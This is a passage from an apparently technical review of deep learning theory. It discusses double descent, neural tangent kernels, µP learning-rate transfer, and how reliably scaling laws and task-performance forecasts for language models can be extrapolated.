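The opposing view, which Wilson himself calls mainstream, is that these effects require rethinking generalisation. Zhang and colleagues repeated this view in 2021, and Bartlett and colleagues described benign overfitting as one of the key mysteries of deep learning.

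Wilson is right that the effects are not unique to neural networks, since Belkin and colleagues found double descent in random forests, and linear regression has both the double descent peak and benign overfitting. His examples are less convincing as explanations of a particular network. In his polynomial example, Wilson wrote the bias towards simple functions into the penalty. In his linear example of double descent, every added feature is a noisy copy of the correct answer, so adding features must eventually help. Nobody wrote down a deep network's bias or knows in advance how well it matches a given task.

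He also uses "benign overfitting" more loosely than Bartlett does. With the partly wrong CIFAR10 labels, the models still performed reasonably, but their accuracy declined steadily as the share of wrong labels grew.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an explanation. The bounds Wilson relies on account for a network's success only after training. Predicting that success before training would require knowing why training leads to compressible networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem biased towards simpler solutions.

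### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

Double descent shows that a trend among small models can reverse. Someone who tested Belkin and colleagues' random-feature models only up to 10,000 features would have concluded that larger ones were useless, when they were the best. The peak is also narrow, so a developer who tests only a few sizes may miss it and then choose a size that falls on it. Learning curves can reverse too. In the regression table, the excess risk falls from 3.7 to 3 between 100 and 500 examples, which suggests that more data will help, but it is 10.4 at 909 examples.

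Training error can help identify when extrapolation is unreliable. If a model can only just fit its training data exactly, and was trained without early stopping or regularisation, its test error is a poor guide to that of a slightly larger model. Further from this threshold, the experiments suggest that larger models usually do better, but they give no formula for how much better. Power-law loss curves, covered in a later section, are an attempt to provide one.

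For linear regression, the theory does give numerical predictions, and Hastie and colleagues' formula for the risk matched simulations with only 200 examples. The formula requires the noise level, the signal strength and the correlations between features, and nobody knows these for the features that a deep network learns. The predicted risk is also an average over new inputs from the same distribution, so it does not cover inputs from other distributions or rare failures.

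A theorem by Belkin and colleagues does bound the error at every input in a region, for smooth interpolating functions and noiseless labels. The bound shrinks as exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input values and B is a constant. For images with 784 pixels, (n/log n)^(1/d) is 1.009 with 10,000 examples and 1.023 with a billion, so extra data hardly improve the bound. The large number of input values also made testing on a grid infeasible.

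Theories of double descent and implicit regularisation identify conditions that favour good generalisation in deep networks: the signal is concentrated in a few strong directions, the model can spread noise over many weak ones, and the training procedure tends towards solutions that suit the task. They make it less surprising that a network with no training error can predict new data well. Checking whether a given network meets these conditions requires knowing more about the data distribution than training error reveals, and a held-out test measures performance on new data more directly.

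## Is a theory that predicts network performance emerging?

Hastie and colleagues' formula predicts the test error of linear regression before anyone fits the model. Since 2018, theorists have made similar predictions for some neural networks. Stanovsky and colleagues' claim that deep learning has no causal theory is therefore too sweeping. But existing theories cover either simplified networks or quantities other than the error rate.

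### Networks of infinite width

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but for small changes in the weights the dependence is nearly linear. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for input x changes per unit change in each weight. The approximation holds these gradients fixed at their starting values, which turns training into linear regression with the gradients as features. The output can still be a complicated function of x.

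For extremely wide networks, the approximation stays accurate throughout training. In a common set-up, a hidden layer of m units feeds the output through weights of about 1/√m. To raise the output by 1, each unit has to change by only 1/√m, because m such changes, each multiplied by 1/√m, add up to 1. With a million units, each changes by 0.001. As the width goes to infinity, each unit's change shrinks to zero, but the output can still change as much as training requires.

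The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). It measures how strongly a training step on x′ affects the output for x. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that, with squared error and small steps, the whole course of training can be solved exactly if the kernel stays fixed. The errors on n training examples split into n patterns, which are the eigenvectors of the n by n table of kernel values. Each pattern shrinks independently as exp(−μt/n), where μ is its eigenvalue and t is training time, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue shrinks ten times as fast.

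The kernel also has eigenvalues λᵢ over the whole input distribution, and these predict test error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite several groups that derived such predictions. In one version, the function to be learned is a sum of patterns with coefficients vᵢ, the labels have noise with variance σ², and training continues until the network fits all n examples. The expected squared error on a new example is then approximately

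n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²), with Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

Lᵢ is the share of pattern i that the network learns, and κ is the value that makes these shares add up to n. Each extra example therefore raises this sum by one, and most of the increase goes to patterns with large eigenvalues that the network has not yet learned. If all eigenvalues are equal, the formula reduces to the one by Hastie and colleagues for models with more weights than examples.

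For example, if ten patterns have eigenvalue 1 and a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001, a network trained on 100 noiseless examples learns 99 percent of each strong pattern and 9 percent of each weak one. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the predicted error is about 0.0001 for a target made of strong patterns and 1.01 for a target made of weak ones. The training error is zero in both cases.

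Simon and colleagues report that such predictions closely match the measured test error of networks in this regime. The predictions support extrapolation to new inputs and larger training sets from the same distribution, without training the network first. They require the coefficients vᵢ, which describe the right answers and which, for a real task, a developer has to estimate from labelled data.

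### When features change

Fixed gradients also mean fixed features, so a linearised network cannot adapt its features to the task. As a result, the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. Suppose the right answer for an image of 784 pixels is the square of one weighted sum of the pixels. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all input directions alike, so the linearised network has to learn a separate coefficient for each of the 307,720 squares and pairwise products of pixels. A network that can change its features needs to learn only the 784 weights in the sum.

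Theorists call training rich if the features change, unlike in the lazy training described earlier. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate a network of three units. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three units used. With a smaller multiplier, each unit has to change more to produce the same output.

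The same adjustment gives a different infinite-width limit. If the output weights shrink as 1/m instead of 1/√m, each unit has to change by about 1, however wide the layer is. Infinitely wide networks can therefore learn features, but the kernel changes during training, so the formula for test error no longer applies. Theorists have solved some special cases, such as two-layer networks with quadratic activation functions, but they have no general formula to replace it.

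Lazy training may still describe fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear in the weights, which would make kernel predictions more relevant to fine-tuning than to the original training.

### Following the kernel through training

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) propose a theory that allows the kernel to change. They recalculate it from the current weights at every moment and add up its effects over the whole run. The total effect separates the possible patterns of training error into a signal channel, where training reduced the error, and a reservoir, where it had no effect.

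Litman and Guo prove that error in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction. For example, a training set might contain the same input twice, with target values 1 and 3. The network must give both copies the same output, so the best output for the pair is 2. The remaining errors of +1 and −1 produce equal and opposite changes to the weights, which cancel, so they never affect the prediction for any other input. The general proof uses the same idea.

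This result explains less about benign overfitting than Litman and Guo claim. They attribute benign overfitting to noise in the reservoir, but a network that fits every noisy label exactly has removed all of its training error, so none of that error was in the reservoir. Under squared loss, their measure of how much training acted on a pattern takes its maximum value for any fully fitted pattern, whether signal or noise.

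They have a second argument about noise in the signal channel. Training on small random batches moves the weights steadily in directions on which the examples agree, while random differences between batches mostly cancel. The movement due to signal grows in proportion to training time, while the random movement grows only with the square root of training time. However, the proof that memorised noise contributes little also assumes that replacing two training examples barely changes the relevant gradients. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, because learning theorists have long known that training generalises well if it depends little on individual examples.

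The central theorem concerns the relationship between training and test outputs. Let U_S and U_Q be the network's outputs on the training and test inputs, and let s and T be two moments in training. Then

U_Q(T) − U_Q(s) = A(U_S(T) − U_S(s)),

where A is a matrix calculated from the gradients along the run. The theorem assumes that training is continuous instead of proceeding in steps, that the outputs depend smoothly on the weights, and that the loss is quadratic, such as squared error. It doesn't require a wide network, a fixed kernel or independent sampling. Language models usually train on a different loss, for which the equation may leave a remainder.

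Litman and Guo tested the equation on a network whose kernel had moved from its starting value by up to 4.8 times its original size, far outside the lazy regime. The predicted changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 0.165. The theorem implies an exact match, so the discrepancy presumably comes from finite training steps and numerical approximation. A correlation of 0.991 still allows sizeable errors, typically about 13 percent of the spread in the values even after the best possible rescaling.

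More importantly, the equation describes a completed training run. Calculating A requires the gradients for the test inputs at every stage of training. Anyone with the trained network and those inputs can get the outputs by running the network. The theorem therefore can't forecast outputs before training or provide information about inputs whose gradients nobody has calculated.

Litman and Guo prove that the training record alone could not provide this information. They take any network and add a term whose value and slope are zero at every training input but not at a chosen unseen input. The original and altered networks have the same outputs and gradients on all training examples throughout training, yet their outputs for the unseen input change by different amounts. Ruling out such cases requires an assumption about how smoothly the output varies between inputs, like the limit on the rate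 of change that made grid testing possible.

Litman and Guo do derive a bound under such an assumption. It depends on the largest distance from any possible input to the nearest training example. As with testing on a grid, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the inputs vary. They acknowledge that the bound is most informative when the inputs vary in only a few independent ways.

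The paper also claims an exact way to train on population risk without validation data. At each training step, the method uses each example in a batch to test the update computed from the others. It updates a weight only if μ² > σ²/(b − 1), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that weight's gradient across a batch of b examples. With 101 examples, the absolute value of the mean must exceed a tenth of the standard deviation. The calculation estimates how fast a small step reduces population risk, not how large that risk is. It also requires fresh examples, so it may no longer be exact once training reuses data.

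The rule performed well in small experiments. A two-layer Transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard training method. A network with 1.8 million weights, trained on noisy data to solve a physics equation, reached a target error in 1,400 steps instead of 3,300. Litman and Guo also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion weights on human preferences, after deliberately reversing 30 percent of them. It predicted clean preferences with 64.1 percent accuracy, compared with 56.6 percent for AdamW. These results support the training rule but do not test whether the theory can predict a network's error. No independent assessment of the theory seems to have appeared yet.

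### Learning rates that transfer

Theory has had more practical success with a narrower problem, choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually find a good one by trial and error, which is too expensive for the largest models. They would like to tune a small model and reuse the result, but under the usual conventions the best learning rate falls as networks get wider.

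With the Adam training method, the learning rate for hidden weights should shrink as layers get wider. A hidden unit multiplies m inputs by m weights and adds up the results. The starting weights are random and have sizes of about 1/√m, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum is about 1. Training changes, however, tend to move the sum in the same direction. Each Adam step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, so the sum can change by about ηm. Widening the layer from 256 to 4,096 units makes this change 16 times larger, so the learning rate for those weights should be 16 times smaller.

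The maximal update parameterisation (µP) applies this reasoning to every layer. It writes the learning rate as η₀ × width^c, where theory gives the exponent c for each type of layer, so developers need to tune only η₀. Yang and Hu showed in 2021 that for any choice of exponents that keeps the network stable and able to learn, the features at infinite width either stay fixed, as with the neural tangent kernel, or change during training. µP is the choice that lets them change as much as possible.

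Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this on Transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With the usual conventions, the best learning rate fell as width increased, but with µP it stayed nearly constant. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for GPT-3 at that size, and the tuning used 7 percent as much computation as the training.

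Later work extended the approach to depth. Many networks add each layer's output to a running total. If the contributions of 100 layers behave like random steps, their sum is about 10 times as large as one contribution, so dividing each by √100 keeps the total stable. If they all point the same way, the sum is 100 times as large, so the right divisor is 100. Both rules give a well-defined limit as the number of layers goes to infinity, but Transformers trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it is unclear which limit is more important to study.

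They also concede that the theory behind µP does not fully explain its success. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity, whereas developers train models whose width is much smaller than the size of their datasets. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stabilises at modest widths, and the limit alone does not guarantee this. Recent studies suggest that a few statistics of the network largely determine the best settings and stabilise quickly as width grows.

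µP does support extrapolation to larger models, but what it extrapolates is a training setting. It doesn't say how low the larger model's loss will be or what mistakes the model will make.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and his 13 co-authors argue that results like these are the beginnings of a single scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They point to five lines of evidence: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings, and regularities that recur across very different systems. A researcher can record every weight of a network at every training step and easily repeat the experiment, unlike a physicist studying an unfamiliar material.

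One of their empirical laws concerns curvature, which measures how sharply the training loss bends as the weights change. On a simple bowl with curvature a, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa at each step. Once a exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In three types of network trained on CIFAR-10 without random batches, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η, which is 100 for a learning rate of 0.02, and stayed there. Theorists have since explained why the resulting oscillations push the weights back towards flatter regions instead of making training diverge, and their equations closely match the measured path of the weights.

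Simon and colleagues cite image generators as an example of recurring regularities. Generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that much of what a network learns comes from the data rather than the details of its design. They caution that other evidence, from comparisons of networks' internal representations, depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

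Sceptics object that decades of work have produced no theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments now provide rapid feedback, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These are good reasons to continue, but they don't show that the effort will succeed. Another objection is that solvable networks are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories can be useful before a complete one exists, and µP supports this answer. They accept that a theory of whole language models will take a long time.

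Much of the theory is still missing, and Simon and colleagues list ten open problems. Theorists have no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs, no mathematical description of natural data, and no precise definition of a feature. They also cannot explain why Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent, or reliably calculate the exponents of scaling laws in advance. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve these problems within the next decade.

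It's unclear whether the solutions will form a single theory. Simon and colleagues propose that finite networks approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They call this the discretization hypothesis and say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide. Zhao is more cautious about unification and notes that a single deep learning phenomenon may have several incompatible idealisations.

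Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, has a similar goal but uses different tools. Classical statistics assumes that each setting of the weights gives a different function, but in a neural network, many settings give the same function. Watanabe replaces the number of weights with a learning coefficient λ, which reflects the shape of the region of best-fitting weights. For a large number n of independent examples, the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner, which averages the predictions of all plausible weights, is about λ/n. In an ordinary model with two weights, λ is 1. If the output depends only on the product of the two weights and the true product is zero, λ is 1/2, so the expected excess loss is about half as large. The result does not directly apply to the usual practice of training one network by gradient descent. Some interpretability researchers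 now use the theory to study how a network's structure changes during training.

### Accurate averages and rare failures

Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to prove rigorous bounds on the worst case. This avoids the looseness of generalisation bounds, but it does not guarantee how an individual network will perform, because that network may differ from the typical result of the same training procedure.

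An accurate prediction of the overall error rate also gives little information about rare failures. Suppose a mature theory predicted the digit reader's error rate of 0.5 percent to within one hundredth of its value. This would be a remarkable success, but the prediction could still be off by 50 errors per million digits. The postal service wanted to know whether the network reads a 1 as a 9 less than once in a million digits. The network could never make that error, or make it ten times too often, and the theory's prediction would still be accurate to within 50 errors per million.

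Statistical mechanics offers some hope, because it can predict rare fluctuations as well as averages. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' calculations for random networks are a step in this direction. But a rare failure in a trained network may depend on a few unusual training examples and a small part of the weights, details that a theory of aggregate behaviour leaves out. Simon and colleagues say their theory should not aim to describe everything, and they expect it to break down in many special cases. They hope it will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work, partly by supporting research into networks' internal mechanisms, but predicting rare failures is not among their ten open problems.

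## How far can scaling laws be extrapolated?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or task performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a larger model they have not yet trained. Support for this extrapolation comes mainly from past measurements, because no theory yet predicts the loss of a large language model from its design.

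### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of training text and the compute. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, each tenfold increase in any of these multiplies the loss by the same factor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists Kaplan's exponent for compute as 0.050, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Nearly all later studies that fitted the same kind of curve found a similar exponent.

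Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training text. For a budget ten times larger, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built large models such as GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Gopher, with 280 billion. They trained both on about 300 billion tokens.

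Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every model. Partway through a long schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would achieve. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million weights.

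To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, and did better on nearly all other tasks. Kaplan's curves had fitted their data well over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could not have told from the fit that the advice based on the curves was wrong.

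### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a model with N weights and D training tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know whether "She ordered a" continues with "coffee" or "pizza". A/N^α is the extra loss that the model's limited size would cause even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. Loss is measured as in the bounds for language models, but with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

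Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because shifting a little compute between model size and data then no longer lowers the loss. If α = β, N and D should both grow as the square root of compute.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from the coloured dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs and fitted the formula again. The original constants fit these results poorly, for two reasons. The published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors also confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The early stop made the reported confidence intervals so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues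 estimate they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Before rounding, the original formula was

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849,

and the refit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The table applies both to three models with 20 tokens per weight. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Weights and tokens | Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
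|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | Original | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 |
| 1 billion, 20 billion | Refit | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | Original | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | Refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10 trillion, 200 trillion | Original | 1.693 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 1.744 |
| 10 trillion, 200 trillion | Refit | 1.817 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 1.844 |

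At 1 billion weights, well inside the range of the training runs, the predictions agree to within 0.001. At Chinchilla's size they differ by 0.053, or by 0.037 with the rounded constants from the published paper. At 10 trillion weights they differ by 0.10 with either set of constants.

A gap of 0.10 corresponds to a large difference in compute. With 20 tokens per weight, the refit predicts that reaching a loss of 1.844 takes about 20,000 times Chinchilla's compute, while the original constants predict about 15 times.

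The constants also affect how developers should divide a training budget between weights and tokens. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 per weight and their other two methods also gave about 20. The refitted constants agree with 20. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now often train small models for much longer, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per weight.

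### Why similar fits diverge

The first two rows of the table show the cause of the divergence. The original constants attribute 0.12 more of the loss to limited data and 0.12 less to E. At 1 billion weights these differences cancel, but more data can reduce only the data term, not E. Within a limited range, a loss that falls slowly towards a low floor looks almost the same as one that falls quickly towards a higher floor. Only models close to the floor can show where it is, and developers cannot yet afford them.

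Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much extrapolations can differ between curves fitted to the same data, using four published series of training runs. They fitted Hoffmann's formula in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest training compute, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series, in the compute they predicted for the same loss. Part of this spread arose because the usual method had not found the best fit, leaving a fitting error 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. But better fitting may not remove the spread, because in an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors both within 1 percent of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

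Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of predictions from near-best fits instead of a single curve. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss within the range of the data. The predictions from the lowest and highest constants in a block therefore bound all the others from that block, much as two test results bound a monotonic program's output in Bishop and colleagues' method. If the smallest possible error in a block is larger than that of a fit already found, the algorithm discards the block. Otherwise it splits the block and repeats the check. The resulting range is mathematically certain for curves of the assumed form, but the method doesn't guarantee that larger models will follow that form.

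A formula that fits the tested range much better can extrapolate only slightly better. *Skaling* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in one large set of training runs, yet its error rose from 0.77 inside the fitted range to 2.46 far outside it. A new formula, in which model size and data interact, reduced the error to 0.41 inside the range but only to 2.32 far outside it.

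Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million weights and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings per size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. µP, described earlier, addresses a related problem by transferring learning rates between sizes.

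Even with thorough tuning, Lourie and colleagues found that long extrapolations were unreliable. When they fitted curves to several independent samples, using 128 runs per estimate, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because the estimates of E varied widely. This can affect practical decisions. In a comparison of two Transformer designs, one was better at every size they tested. The curves predicted that the other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own E, but not if both shared the same E.

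The choice of which results to include can matter as much as the choice of formula. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length doubles every 196 days if the fit includes models since 2019, but every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 320 minutes in the same publication. Extending the trend from there by one year gives about 19 hours at the slower rate and 92 hours at the faster one. To choose between these rates, a forecaster has to decide whether progress really sped up in 2024, which the fit does not establish. Both forecasts are also above 16 hours, and METR said in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure lengths beyond that, so the tasks could not be used to tell which forecast was right.

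### Forecasts made in advance

The best-known successful forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the final losses of smaller models, where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is added. These models used between about one ten-billionth and one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the data covered about six orders of magnitude and the forecast extended the curve by another four. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it closely matched the model's final loss.

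OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is strong evidence that a careful developer can predict loss over a factor of 10,000 in compute. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave consistently at different scales and trained the small models the same way as GPT-4. But this is one forecast by one company, which did not publish GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Companies also have more reason to publish successful forecasts than failed ones.

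The forecast covered only GPT-4's average loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. It did not cover which tasks GPT-4 would be able to do or how it would behave with users. OpenAI separately predicted how often GPT-4 would solve some programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but noted that other abilities were still hard to predict.

Some behaviour may hardly depend on loss. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 texts with Chinchilla and scored their toxicity automatically. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, even though Chinchilla was clearly better at predicting text. Predicting Chinchilla's loss perfectly would therefore have been almost no help in predicting how toxic its output would be.

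### From loss to task performance

Developers often try to predict task performance by first predicting the loss, then using that to predict the score. In the simplest version, the score is y = a·exp(cx) + b, where x is the loss on a fixed collection of text.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked this relationship on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, fitted it closely. On the others, as models improved, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. The 39 percent figure applies only to these tasks and fairly small models, and it measures how well the formula fitted existing results, not how far off a forecast would have been. Averages over many tasks are usually smoother because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel, but that does not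 help a developer who needs to know about one dangerous ability.

The trend also changed with details that seem unimportant. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both cases.

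They then compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and another group had both used, and found that three showed different trends in the two studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A wider range of models can fix the problem with BoolQ. The difference on CommonsenseQA is more worrying, because a developer may not know which details of a test will change the curve.

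### Sudden jumps and reversals

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, which nobody could have predicted by extending the flat part of the curve.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric creates many of these sudden jumps in performance. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time, independently of the others, answers correctly 0.1 percent of the time. That rises to 2.8 percent at 70 percent accuracy per token, and to 35 percent at 90 percent. Steady improvement in accuracy per token can therefore look like a sudden jump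 in the share of correct answers.

The weakest of these models would probably answer nothing correctly on a 200-question test, but its accuracy per token would already show how close it came. The extreme-value forecasts described earlier use near misses in a similar way. A smoother metric makes the jump in correct answers easier to predict, but the jump can still matter in practice, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

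Changing the metric does not remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only when the loss falls below a certain threshold. In principle, a developer who knew the threshold could use a loss forecast to estimate how much compute the ability requires. But developers can find the threshold only after some model has crossed it, and Du and colleagues warn that past trends may not hold for larger models.

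Performance can also get worse with scale, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues collected examples in 2023. In one, called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. The sample questions in the prompt all involve good bets that won or bad bets that lost, and larger models increasingly judged the final bet by its outcome instead of its odds. GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered almost perfectly. As with double descent, extending the curve from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

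### Predictors that learn from past training runs

Because task scores follow so many different patterns, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts them with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion weights, each tested on 66 tasks. It predicts the task scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20 percent of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual words in a sample of text.

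The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves relating score to loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the advantage of the true future loss. The curves' errors were about four times as high on model families that differed from the training runs in data, size and design as on runs that differed only in their random starting point. The network still did better on those families. Its uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with 77.6 percent of results falling inside ranges that should have contained 80 percent.

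Much of the improvement seems to come from using the early part of each run, which the S-shaped curves do not use. A version of the network given only past scores, without loss data, had an average error of 2.1 points on MMLU, compared with 2.0 for the full version and 3.6 for the S-shaped curves. Forecasting the rest of a run from its start is also easier than predicting a larger model's performance from smaller models. The network's accuracy depends on new runs resembling past ones. The largest model tested had 12 billion weights, so the results do not show how well the network would forecast the performance of frontier models.

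Another approach is to compare models by loss without predicting their capabilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. This held across different sizes, designs, training settings and tokenizers. Lourie and colleagues checked a few tasks, such as easy science questions, and found that both of their Transformer designs followed the same curve.

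If this holds generally, a developer can choose between two designs by checking which costs less to train to a given loss. The finding also helps explain why changing the data disrupted the trends in the 2025 study. But it only relates models that have reached the same loss. When a new model reaches a lower loss than any before it, no earlier model is comparable, so its new abilities are still unknown.

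### Where the exponents come from

A theory that explained the exponents might show how far a scaling law will hold. But Simon and colleagues still list predicting the exponents as an open problem, and they say nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law at all.

Some explanations start from the geometry of the data. Sharma and Kaplan, and later Bahri and colleagues in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), assume that the data vary in d independent ways, where d is much smaller than the number of input values. A network with N weights can divide this d-dimensional space into roughly N cells, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network's output is a straight-line approximation within each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss is roughly proportional to the error squared, so it falls as N^(−4/d). The loss falls more slowly with more dimensions, for the same reason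 that more dimensions made testing on a grid infeasible.

This is hard to test on language models because the implied value of d depends heavily on how researchers fit the curve. The refit exponent of 0.3478 would imply about 12 dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues, who left out E, found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which would imply about 53.

Bahri and colleagues also show that the exponent depends on which resource is scarce. If a model of fixed size already has plenty of data, the remaining loss due to limited data shrinks roughly as 1/D, regardless of the dimension. A developer therefore can't apply a slope measured in one regime to another.

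Michaud and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation, which treats language as a large collection of separate skills, some needed far more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and larger models learn more skills, starting with the most common. After a model has learned the n most common skills, the loss due to the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 0.35, learning ten times as many skills removes a little over half of this loss. The total loss falls smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly, so smooth loss curves are compatible with emergent abilities.

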